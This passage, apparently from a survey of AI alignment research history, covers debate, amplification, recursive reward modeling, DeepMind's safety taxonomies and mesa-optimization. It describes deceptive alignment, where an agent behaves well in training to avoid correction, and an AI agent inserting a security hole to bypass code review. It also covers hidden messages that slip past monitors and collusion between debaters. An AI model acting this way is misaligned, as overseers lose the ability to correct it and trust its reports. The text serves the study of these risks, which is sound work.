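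The method depends on the assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of the agent to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is easier than managing a human team, because the copies can work one after another and have no careers or office politics. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies do only 10 percent better than one, the agent can still learn from them. The assumption is plausible because human organizations often outperform individuals, but that doesn't show that every important task can be divided this way.

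They tested the method on five small problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One involves a permutation, a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to another. The question is where an item ends up after many steps. The program breaks it down using

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

To find an item's place after 12 steps, for example, the program queries the agent for the item's place after 6 steps, then for its place 6 steps after that. The program can look up a single step directly, but the 6-step answers come from the agent and might be wrong.

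| Problem at full size | Question | Uses of the hand-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of 64 items | Where is x after k steps? | 7,000 |
| 64 variables defined from one another | What is the value of x? | 6,000 |
| Function of six binary digits | What is its sum over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| 64 points grouped into trees | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | 20,000 |
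| 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | 24,000 |

The agents learned all five problems almost as quickly as agents trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to break a question down, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. This is evidence that the process can work without collapsing, even though the agent keeps learning from answers its own copies helped to produce.

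The researchers chose problems that a program could divide perfectly, so, as they said, the experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, which is the central assumption. Errors can also build up. If the agent answers 6-step questions correctly 99 percent of the time, a 12-step answer that combines two of those answers is right about 98 percent of the time, and the agent then learns from that slightly worse answer. In the experiments, accuracy fell a little with each level.

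The agents in these tests imitated the combined answers, so they had no incentive to fool anyone. But the researchers suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the combined judgments and training the agent to maximize it. That would restore the incentive to find actions that the person and the assistants overrate.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave a second agent the task of finding faults. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

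Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither agent expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only the line of argument that the agents considered most likely to win, not every possible argument.

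Debate is one answer to the Arbital comment about eliciting negative arguments, because it rewards the second agent for supplying them. If Alice hides a message in a picture of a cat, Bob could show the judge the message and the steps that encrypt it, and the judge could check that they produce the digits in the picture. Bob could do this only if he knew what Alice did. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each agent access to the other's internal computations, which they thought would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

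"AI safety via debate" (2018) assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent playing as well as possible should tell the truth, because any lie would give its opponent a way to win. A counting problem shows how a weak judge might benefit. Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and because her two counts have to add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that half again, and after ten divisions a single number is left. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

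Irving and colleagues generalized this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can quickly check a single proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With a debate of suitable length, the same kind of judge can handle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if they take an enormous amount of time. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who follows an exact procedure. Irving and colleagues called its application to people an analogy and wrote that whether debate works with real judges is an empirical question.

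### A judge who sees six pixels

Their first experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six of an image's bright pixels. It had been trained to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels, and its accuracy was 48.2 percent with four pixels and 59.4 percent with six. In a debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

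| Pixels shown | Random pixels (% correct) | Debate, liar can change digits (% correct) | Debate, liar must commit to one digit (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The last column is high partly because the liar had to commit to one digit, which left the honest player only one alternative to refute. Pixels that rule out a 7 may not rule out a 9, and a liar who could change digits would exploit that. The judge's having to choose between two digits instead of ten doesn't fully explain the result, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any lie won.

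The setup favored honesty in one way, because the players could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them. But it handicapped the honest player, who could reveal only bright pixels. The most successful lies claimed that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9, and a single dark pixel where the 8 should have a stroke would have exposed the first lie. Debate depends on the evidence debaters can show the judge as well as on their skill.

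The players were search programs that tried thousands of possible moves against the actual judge, so the test didn't show that agents can learn to debate. The judge was also a program, not a human. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Based only on informal games, they reported that lying was extremely difficult for people who knew how to play.

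### Where honest debaters might lose

The paper discusses the weaknesses of its proposal at length. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may have to rely on premises that both agents know to be true but the judge rejects. Judges may also fail to follow a long argument, even when each step is simple. To check a proof of several thousand pages, Alice has to name the first mistake in it. This prevents her from rejecting one line after another, but the judge must still decide whether a step follows without knowing what most of its terms mean.

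Some claims rest on many weak pieces of evidence, but a debate follows only one line of argument. One debater, Alice, can summarize all the evidence and let her opponent, Bob, challenge any part of the summary. This works if the judge only has to add the pieces together, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure it would work in general. Chance events cause another difficulty. Suppose Alice simulates 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads. Bob can't point to any impossible toss, even though the chance of 100 heads is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. He can point to the total in this case, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such an obvious sign would always exist.

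They also admitted that training very capable AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". The obvious alternative, rewarding both agents when both are honest, requires an independent measure of honesty, which nobody has. Without one, the agents could agree on a consistent story and both be rewarded for it. Competition makes such collusion harder, but only if the agents are evenly matched, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training two copies of the same network helps keep them equal.

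A debate may also end without a clear answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends that claim. If the defense were too easy, agents would claim ignorance on every hard question. They considered honest ignorance acceptable but thought a successful lie could be disastrous, so debate could still be safe even if it often ended in "don't know".

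Debate and amplification are closely related, and Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In amplification, a person has to think of the useful questions, whereas a debating agent looks for the weakest point in its opponent's argument, which might be one that no person would think to ask about. The disadvantage of debate is that the agents compete for the judge's approval, while an agent in basic amplification only imitates answers.

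### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) extended learning from human judgments in a similar way. A user first trains an agent A₁ on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A₂ in turn helps evaluate A₃, and so on. The assisting agent might summarize large amounts of data, solve part of a problem or help interpret what is happening inside the next agent.

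A user training an agent to write fantasy novels would need far too long to read every draft, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each assistant has an easier task than the novelist and learns from people who can judge that task. The paper compares this to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. The user's judgments guide every level, but the user leaves more and more details to the assistants.

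This assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, and that each assistant's task is simpler than the one it helps to judge. The assistants must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, the novelist may sacrifice the plot to improve whatever the others measure. Leike's group suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another criticize what the proposal leaves out, which adds an element of debate.

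The 2018 paper illustrated the procedure with thought experiments and had no experiment like the digit test. It warned readers not to treat the approach as a plan that would produce an aligned agent if carried out. The approach was a list of questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling could be extended that far.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The assumption often holds in everyday life. Most people can enjoy a good novel without being able to write one, and a student can check a proof that took a mathematician years to find. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* mentions peer review as another example, since scientists routinely assess papers they couldn't have written.

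A peer reviewer usually assumes that the authors did the experiments they describe. Judging an honest attempt is different from judging work by an agent that has learned what its judges overlook. In the case of the plagiarized novel, the overseer can judge the prose perfectly and still miss that it was copied. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had also learned what its judges overlooked, without any intent to deceive.

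The loan summaries in Google DeepMind's 2025 experiment, which conveyed applicants' nationality through their tone, resemble MIRI's secret messages. A better monitor could have caught this by comparing summaries of applicants who differed only in nationality, but someone would first have had to think of that test. It was hard to say what form an agent's reports should take because someone would have had to think of such a test for every possible offense.

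The three 2018 proposals rely on the assumption to different degrees. Recursive reward modeling needs it at every level. In amplification, the person has to choose useful questions and combine the answers, which may be possible even for someone who can't judge the final result. A debate judge only has to recognize the better side once the agents have narrowed the dispute, as in the prime-counting example. Debate is therefore the least demanding of the three in theory, but it also gives its agents the strongest reason to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

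Irving and colleagues suggested ways to improve the judges, including practice, better instructions and a majority vote. A vote helps only if the judges are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote adds nothing. If their mistakes are independent but each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time, so adding judges makes the result worse.

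*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that some of the most important judgments in AI safety are of this kind. It considers a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to make their successors safe. That research must produce an estimate, both accurate and reassuring, of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (roughly, secretly working against the people in charge). The paper describes the work behind this estimate as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they lack clear criteria and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed.

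Measuring alignment is one such task. Developers can't safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so the judge has to rely on indirect evidence. Assistants might still expose a bad argument about that evidence. But the debaters in the digit test could settle a dispute by revealing a pixel of the real image, and they may have no comparable evidence about the behavior of a system that nobody can safely test.

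## DeepMind's division into specification, robustness and assurance, 2018

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all aim to give a system the right objective. In September 2018, DeepMind's safety team called this aim specification and treated it as one of three parts of technical AI safety, alongside robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini set out this division in the first post on the team's new blog. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2018), announced the blog on 27 September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

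The next year, a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, took the three areas as its program. The workshop's call, *Safe Machine Learning*, describes specification as "defining the purpose of the system", robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation.

| Area | Problems in the workshop's list |
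|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking; side effects; fairness |
| Robustness | Adaptation to change; verification; worst-case performance; safe exploration |
| Assurance | Interpretability; monitoring; privacy; interruptibility |

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates all three with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its reward depends on the dirt it collects, it might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a specification problem. It might break a vase because its training included no vases and it hasn't learned that they are fragile, which is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand how it makes decisions and switch it off easily.

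*Concrete Problems* had classed a broken vase as a side effect, which results from a wrong objective, but the vacuum cleaner breaks the vase out of ignorance. The same accident can therefore be a specification problem or a robustness problem, depending on its cause.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

The scheme also distinguishes three levels of specification. Rudner and Toner (2021) explained them to policymakers with the example of a robot that moves a mug, in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

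The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants. For a robot moving a mug, the mug should arrive in the right place within a certain time, and nothing should break. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong destination. The revealed specification is what the robot does in real use.

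Suppose the formula subtracts 1 point per second, 5 per collision, and 20 if the mug doesn't end up on the shelf the user named. A careful trip takes 10 seconds, while a quick one takes 4 but spills the coffee, which the formula doesn't penalize. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot may also bump into a glass table that its camera can't detect. If the named shelf was red in every training kitchen, the robot may have learned to take mugs to whatever is red, so in a kitchen with a white shelf it would carry the mug smoothly to a red cupboard.

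| Behavior | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Careful trip to the named shelf | −10 | None |
| Quick trip that spills the coffee | −4 | Between ideal and design |
| Careful trip with one collision | −15 | Between design and revealed |
| Careful trip to the red cupboard | −30 | Between design and revealed |

The scores help locate the fault. Spilling the coffee scores higher than the careful trip, so the robot is doing what the formula rewards, and the designer should change the formula. The collision and the trip to the cupboard score lower, so the formula already counts them as failures. In its reward modeling agenda of November 2018, DeepMind called this second kind of fault the reward-result gap.

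### What assurance added

Leike and colleagues had sorted their gridworlds in 2017 by whether the reward R differed from the hidden performance measure R\*, which groups failures by their cause. Assurance is instead a set of ways to notice failures and limit the harm. An owner who sees the robot heading for the red cupboard can stop it without knowing whether the formula or the training was at fault.

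The two-way split did not include interpretability, the study of how a system reaches its decisions. Leike and colleagues had left it out, along with formal verification and scalable oversight, because they found such problems hard to turn into gridworlds. But they warned that tests can reveal problems but can't prove there are none, so developers would also need interpretability and formal verification.

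Interruptibility, by contrast, moved from specification in the gridworlds paper to assurance in the workshop's list. This is probably because an off switch is a means of control, which people need most when the specification has already failed, as in Ryan Carey's example of the sign error.

Moving resistance to interruption out of the specification category has a drawback because, according to the workshop call, an agent's reason for resisting is still its reward. DeepMind still counted resistance to shutdown as a specification problem in its reward modeling agenda, published two months after the blog post.

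### A correct reward and another goal

The formula correctly specifies where the mug should go, but the robot has acquired the goal of taking mugs to red places. The three levels cover this failure, since the robot's behavior departs from the design specification. But none of the eleven problems on the workshop's list describes it. The closest is adaptation, the problem of how a system can detect and adjust to conditions that differ from those in its training. Ortega and Maini also counted the creation of dangerous subagents as a specification problem, but the mug robot contains no subagent.

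Putting the red cupboard in the same gap as the glass table obscures the fact that the two failures need different fixes. A better camera would prevent the collision, but it would also make the robot better at finding red cupboards. The designer could correct the goal by training the robot in kitchens with shelves of many colors, but would first have to suspect that color mattered.

The gap is also invisible during training, because a robot whose goal is the named shelf and one whose goal is the red shelf make the same trips and get the same scores. Rudner and Toner define the revealed specification by behavior in the real world, so designers who rely on it may discover the wrong goal only after it has done harm. Researchers might discover it earlier through interpretability if they could tell which features of a kitchen determine the robot's destination. This is a good reason to treat assurance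 as a separate area.

Whether the wrong goal is a specification problem or a robustness problem depends on how specification is defined. If it means defining a system's purpose, as in the workshop call, the designer specified the destination correctly and the robot has a robustness problem. An overview of AI safety from CSET defines specification as ensuring that a system's behavior matches its designer's intentions. By that definition the robot has a specification problem, but so does the robot that hits the glass table, and robustness is no longer a separate area.

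There is some reason to class the wrong goal under specification anyway. More capable systems will take on tasks less and less like their training. Keeping the intended goal under new conditions is therefore central to getting them to do what people want, and the design specification alone can't ensure it.

### Workshops, engineers and policy briefs

The terms reached other fields within weeks. In November 2018, a member of a mailing list for system-safety engineers compared the problem to "The Monkey's Paw", a story about wishes that come true in terrible ways. Alexander (2018), at the University of York, replied in *AI and safety* that DeepMind called this the distinction between revealed and ideal specifications. He added that such discrepancies aren't limited to machine learning, or even to software.

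The ICLR workshop used the scheme to bring together researchers in reinforcement learning, formal verification, fairness and security. Its organizers also wanted people who studied present-day systems to meet those who studied future ones. This breadth made some classifications awkward. For example, the workshop put privacy under assurance, though a system that reveals somebody's medical records could equally well have the wrong objective.

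CSET brought the three areas to policymakers, and Rudner and Toner thanked Maini for feedback on their brief. CSET's overview defines assurance more narrowly than DeepMind did. It covers establishing that human operators can easily analyze and understand a system, and leaves out the ability to stop it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) takes its categories from CSET and roughly equates assurance with interpretability. It also describes the three areas as insufficient for aerospace and adds others.

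Rudner and Toner's real-world examples all concern the gap between ideal and design. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of past hires. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The designers wanted strong candidates but had specified candidates who resembled those past hires. Another example, annual staff training, involves no machine. Managers want employees to understand a topic but require only attendance, so employees sit through the session and mostly ignore it.

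In both cases, the behavior followed the design closely. Rudner and Toner advise policymakers to ask what objective a system has and what perverse behavior it could encourage. These questions might have revealed the spilled coffee but would not have revealed the red cupboard, because the formula penalizes going there. They also warn that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm, for instance if it fails in a way unrelated to specification.

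A similar division appeared in August 2026 in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It splits research on trustworthy systems into specifying the desired behavior, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. It attributes this division to classic safety engineering, not to DeepMind. A wrongly learned goal is easier to classify in this version, as a failure to build a system that meets its specification. Interpretability and robustness tests both belong to verification, and either might catch the failure.

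### DeepMind's four risk areas in 2025

In April 2025 DeepMind used a different classification in a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work, and harms serious enough to affect humanity as a whole. Three of the gridworlds paper's eight authors, Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, also worked on this one.

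| Risk area | What drives the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intends it | A hacker gets help to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly acts against the developer's intent | The AI gives answers it knows are wrong, and they survive human scrutiny |
| Mistakes | The AI doesn't realize what will happen | An agent overloads a power line that needs maintenance |
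| Structural risks | Many parties interact and no single one is at fault | People gradually lose control as AI takes over political and economic decisions |

Shah and colleagues grouped risks that call for similar countermeasures. They noted that the areas overlap and don't cover everything, and they concentrated on misuse and misalignment. They left out mistakes because they thought ordinary safety engineering could make severe harm from them unlikely.

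"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. A system counts as knowing whatever one could in principle find in it or in its training, including a bias that it can't put into words. If an assistant jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake, because its cause lies outside the system.

The spilled coffee comes from the reward and the red cupboard from what the robot learned, so both are misalignment by these definitions. The unseen glass table is a mistake. Under the 2018 levels, the table and the cupboard fell in the same gap.

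Shah and colleagues name two main sources of misalignment. One is specification gaming, which in their usage can result from flawed training data as well as from a flawed reward. The other is goal misgeneralization, which had no name in the 2018 scheme. It occurs when several goals fit the training data and the system learns an unintended one, with bad results in new situations.

Even so, the 2025 paper traces both to the specification, which is incorrect in the first case and underspecified in the second. This makes sense only if the specification includes the training data, because the mug robot's formula distinguished the named shelf from a red cupboard but its training kitchens did not.

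Both sources can contribute to the danger that worried Shah and colleagues most, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. It can behave well in tests to avoid correction. Shah and colleagues thought this required three things:

- Specification gaming, which rewards useful habits such as hiding bad behavior. They considered it very common and hard to avoid.
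- Goal misgeneralization that produces an undesirable long-term goal. They rated this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and had not yet observed it.
- The ability to plan toward goals in new situations, which they thought was very likely to develop as AI improved.

Their illustration is an AI that writes software and earns a reward each time the company deploys one of its changes. It learns to want its changes deployed, when it should want to write good code. Once it has more permissions and less supervision, it inserts a security hole that lets it deploy code without review. The example doesn't separate the two sources well, because the system learned to want exactly what the reward counted. Most of the fault is in the reward, as with the boat in CoastRunners. A clearer case of goal misgeneralization would need a reward that penalized bad code whenever it appeared.

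The paper's defenses still reflect the three areas of 2018. Developers first try to get the specification right by using AI to help them judge the system's work accurately. They then make the system robust by training it on a wider range of situations, especially those that cause failures. In case this doesn't work, they limit the system's access and monitor what it does, as a company would with an employee who might betray it.

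Shah and colleagues also discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. One kind uses the training process as evidence that the system must be pursuing the intended goal. They consider goal misgeneralization a significant challenge to this argument, since developers can't easily show that training covered enough of the situations the system will face. DeepMind researchers had been more confident on this point in their 2018 reward modeling agenda.

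*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the April paper as DeepMind's public alignment agenda. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded that December that he still saw some risk in how systems will generalize once they are powerful enough to take over. He thought researchers could already work on oversight and interpretability by trial and error.

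Google and DeepMind launched an institute for questions about advanced AI on 16 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep AI systems' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Such monitoring falls under assurance in the 2018 division, and it could expose a wrong goal that training had failed to reveal, provided the goal appears in the reasoning.

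## Goals that arise in training, before and after 2019

Long before the term "goal misgeneralization" existed, some researchers worried that training could give a system a goal nobody chose. They discussed this mostly on forums and wikis, and different authors used different names for it.

### Daemons of natural selection

Around 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the worry that an optimization process could produce a new optimizer with different goals, in *Optimization daemons*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. His example is natural selection, which favors DNA that gets itself copied. Selection eventually produced brains that could make plans, and it favored them because their goals at first aligned well with reproduction. Then people began to share knowledge, their abilities grew rapidly, and their goals no longer reliably matched reproduction. Yudkowsky called an optimizer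 that arises in this way a daemon of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons of natural selection.

In the analogy, natural selection stands for training, reproductive success for the reward, and a person for the trained system. The reward is correctly specified, since only organisms that reproduce pass on their genes. Yet most people care more about food, love and comfort than about having as many descendants as possible, and a badly written objective can't explain that difference.

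Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of an advanced AI that optimizes its own internal parts. One part might become a daemon that tries to maximize something that had correlated with the amount of available memory, and it might then take over the whole system. He listed several conditions that would rule this out, such as optimization too weak to produce daemons or a space of possible solutions too simple to contain any. He thought the optimization in all systems of the time was probably too weak, though nobody could be sure.

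The LessWrong Wiki page *Optimization daemons* briefly describes the idea's history. Wei Dai raised a similar idea on a mailing list in December 2003, and Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about daemons at MIRI in February 2017.

### Agents inside a prediction rule

Christiano came to a related worry in 2016 through the theory of prediction. The universal prior is an idealized rule for predicting any sequence of data. It gives every possible computer program a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, and takes a weighted vote among the programs that have fitted the data so far. A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore gets about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times its weight.

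Suppose somebody uses this rule to predict what a camera will record, and makes important decisions based on the predictions. A straightforward program for the camera's data has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out one camera in the whole universe, which takes many bits. Other programs, some of them very short, describe universes with simple laws, where intelligent beings might evolve. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, if such beings wanted to influence the people relying on the predictions, they would have an incentive to change what their universe outputs. They could make the output match the camera's data for years, so that the rule would not reject their program, and then make it predict falsely just before a crucial decision.

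The argument has several weak points. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so the beings couldn't use it themselves or exactly simulate anyone who did. They might also have no way to find out which part of their universe becomes the output. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes an earlier doubt that this was an attack at all, because if a sound reasoner ought to take seriously that it lives in a simulation, then it is correct to expect interference. The writer later moved somewhat toward Christiano's view.

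Nobody trains AI with the universal prior, so the argument gives little indication of how likely the problem is in practice. It does show that good predictions are weak evidence about what produces them, because a search for the best predictor may select something that predicts well to serve its own goals.

### A problem without a settled name

In February 2018 Christiano applied the worry to ordinary machine learning. He separated benign failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but works toward an unintended goal. He thought that alignment with existing methods might prove impossible if the facts turned out to be unlucky, and that the difficulty of guaranteeing good behavior in the worst case was one of the most likely reasons. According to LessWrong Wiki, he linked his words about unlucky facts to Arbital's page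 on daemons.

Christiano discussed three remedies: searching for inputs that cause a malign failure, proving that there are none, and inspecting the network's internal workings. Searching is limited because each further failure can take much longer to find. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching gets to about the 25th, and a thousand years gets only to about the 35th. Inspection looked more promising to him because training develops only the abilities a network uses in training. A malign failure would have to draw on those same abilities, so signs of it might be visible before it occurred. He said he did not work in any of these areas himself.

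Forum comments from about the same time suggest that the problem was new even to people who followed Christiano's work closely. In a discussion of amplification, one participant divided alignment into defining a good target and getting a system to hit it, crediting the distinction to an unpublished document by Dario Amodei. Hitting the target "wasn't really on my radar before", the participant wrote, but "now it seems like a huge deal", and the most likely reason that alignment would fail. Another participant wanted to keep the word "robustness", because machine learning researchers already used it and disliked having their problems renamed. In a separate exchange, participants had to work out whether informed oversight covered a trained system's own goals at all. A few comments can't represent a whole field, but these came from some of the people most likely to have heard of the idea.

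Garrabrant had counted the treacherous turn as an adversarial failure without saying where the adversary would come from. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) gave an answer in *Subsystem Alignment*, a part of *Embedded Agency*. That part appeared on 6 November 2018, though some of its current wording dates from a revision in August 2020.

Engineers search for a program that translates well because this is easier than writing one. If the space of candidates is rich enough, the selected program may itself search for ways to reach a goal. To bring any advantage, it has to solve a simpler problem than the original search, so its goal will probably be a useful stand-in for the original one. For example, a search for good pizza makers might select one that enjoys kneading dough. Designers then have "two chances for misalignment", because the search may have the wrong target and the selected program may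 have a different goal from the search.

*Embedded Agency* also explains why testing can't settle the matter. Suppose a safe program prints 1 forever, while a dangerous one prints 1 for a long time and then 0. The longest possible wait for that 0 grows with the program's length faster than any computable function, so no formula can give a sufficient testing time for programs of every length. This result covers all possible programs, including some that nobody would ever train, so it rules out a general guarantee but leaves open how well tests work on actual neural networks.

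### Forty-eight problems from nine agendas

The 2018 literature review by Everitt and colleagues allows a rough check on how marginal the idea was. One of its diagrams lists 48 problems from nine research agendas. Sorting them by what goes wrong gives these numbers:

| Kind of problem | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or corrupted objective | 17 | Value specification; reward gaming; side effects |
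| Correcting or stopping a system | 7 | Corrigibility; interruptibility |
| Oversight and explanation | 4 | Scalable oversight; explainable decisions |
| Robustness, safe learning and security | 13 | Distributional shift; adversaries |
| Keeping the given goal; decision theory | 4 | Reliability; self-modification |
| Other | 3 | Oracles; AI architectures |
| Goals that arise in training | 0 | |

People need to correct a system mainly when its objective is wrong, so the top two rows belong together and make up half of the list. Reliability comes closest to a learned goal, but the review defines it as getting an agent to keep pursuing "the goals we have designed it with", which assumes the agent had those goals to begin with. Outside the diagram, Everitt and colleagues include Christiano's universal-prior argument among five problems that had received less attention, though they found it unclear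 how much the problem would affect any practical agent.

The count is crude. Safe exploration appears three times because three agendas include it, and Everitt and colleagues had to infer three of the nine agendas from the groups' recent papers. Some labels fit more than one row. The absent supervisor, for example, counts here as a wrong objective but could equally go under oversight. "Distributional shift" is broad enough to include a wrongly learned goal, even if nobody who used the term described one. The zero means only that no agenda gave the problem its own heading.

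### Two objectives where there had been one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) defined the problem in terms other researchers could use. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it contains. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers don't search either.

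Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible networks for one that scores well on the base objective, such as a reward. If the resulting network also searches, for instance by comparing plans, it is an optimizer too, which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer. They took "mesa" from a Greek word they treated as the opposite of "meta", and avoided "daemon" because they thought it suggested something too human. The objective a mesa-optimizer searches for ways to meet is its mesa-objective, or learned objective. Inner alignment is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and outer alignment is the match between the base objective and the programmers' intentions.

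Their formula shows why the learned objective can differ:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

A network with parameters θ selects the behavior π_θ that is best by its own objective, O_mesa, while training selects the θ whose behavior is best by the base objective, O_base. Training never compares the two objectives directly. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will behave identically, so a reward for light can't favor one over the other.

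A stand-in goal may even have an advantage in training. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas an aversion to pain makes that calculation unnecessary. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. This works well while floors are the easiest source of dust, but the robot may later find that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

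Hubinger and colleagues also asked when training would produce a network that searches. Suppose training has a total effort P and must prepare the network for N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Building a search of strength x into the network uses up f(x) of the effort, and the rest goes into ready-made responses. Each situation then benefits from

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

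If training has P = 1,000 units of optimization power, and x units of search ability use up f(x) = 50x of them, the better use of that power depends on how varied the task is. With 10 kinds of situation, putting everything into ready-made responses gives each kind 1,000 / 10 = 100 units, while putting everything into search gives 20. With 1,000 kinds, ready-made responses give 1 and search gives 20. Search gives more once there are more than 50 kinds, so varied tasks favor learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. They had no real example of the phenomenon and said that 2019 systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

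"Risks from Learned Optimization" is also cautious about evolution, an analogy it doesn't expect to "live up to intense scrutiny". Early humans couldn't discover DNA, so they could hardly have made spreading it their goal, but a trained network's inputs may contain plenty of information about its training objective. Evolution is therefore best taken as proof that one optimizer can produce another with different goals, not as an estimate of how often training will do so.

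Omohundro, Bostrom and most of the work of 2016 to 2018 had assumed that a system's goal is the one somebody gave it. Hubinger and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a perfect reward solves only the outer problem, because training on it could still produce a system that pursues something else. Better reward models, debate and inverse reward design all improve the training signal, but none of them by itself determines what a network learns from it.

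### Behaving well in order to stay the same

A learned optimizer might discover the base objective without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system that has internalized an objective, and so pursues it, from one that only represents it as a fact about the world. The second kind of system may score well only to avoid being changed by training. Hubinger and colleagues named this "deceptive alignment", and it worried DeepMind's researchers in 2025.

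The paper's example is an agent on a three-by-three grid. The designers want it to reach corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B during training, the designers' method changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three, which it prefers.

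The calculation holds only if the agent cares about what happens after training has changed its parameters, knows roughly what training selects for, and expects the threat of change to end. An agent that cares only about the present run would go straight to B, and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues said it was unclear when training would produce such long-lasting goals.

Deceptive alignment explains how Bostrom's treacherous turn could arise from training, without a programmer writing the wrong goal. It also undermines the 2017 argument that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because a deceptively aligned agent already earns a high reward during training and no longer has a reason to seek one afterward.

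### The coin at the end of the level

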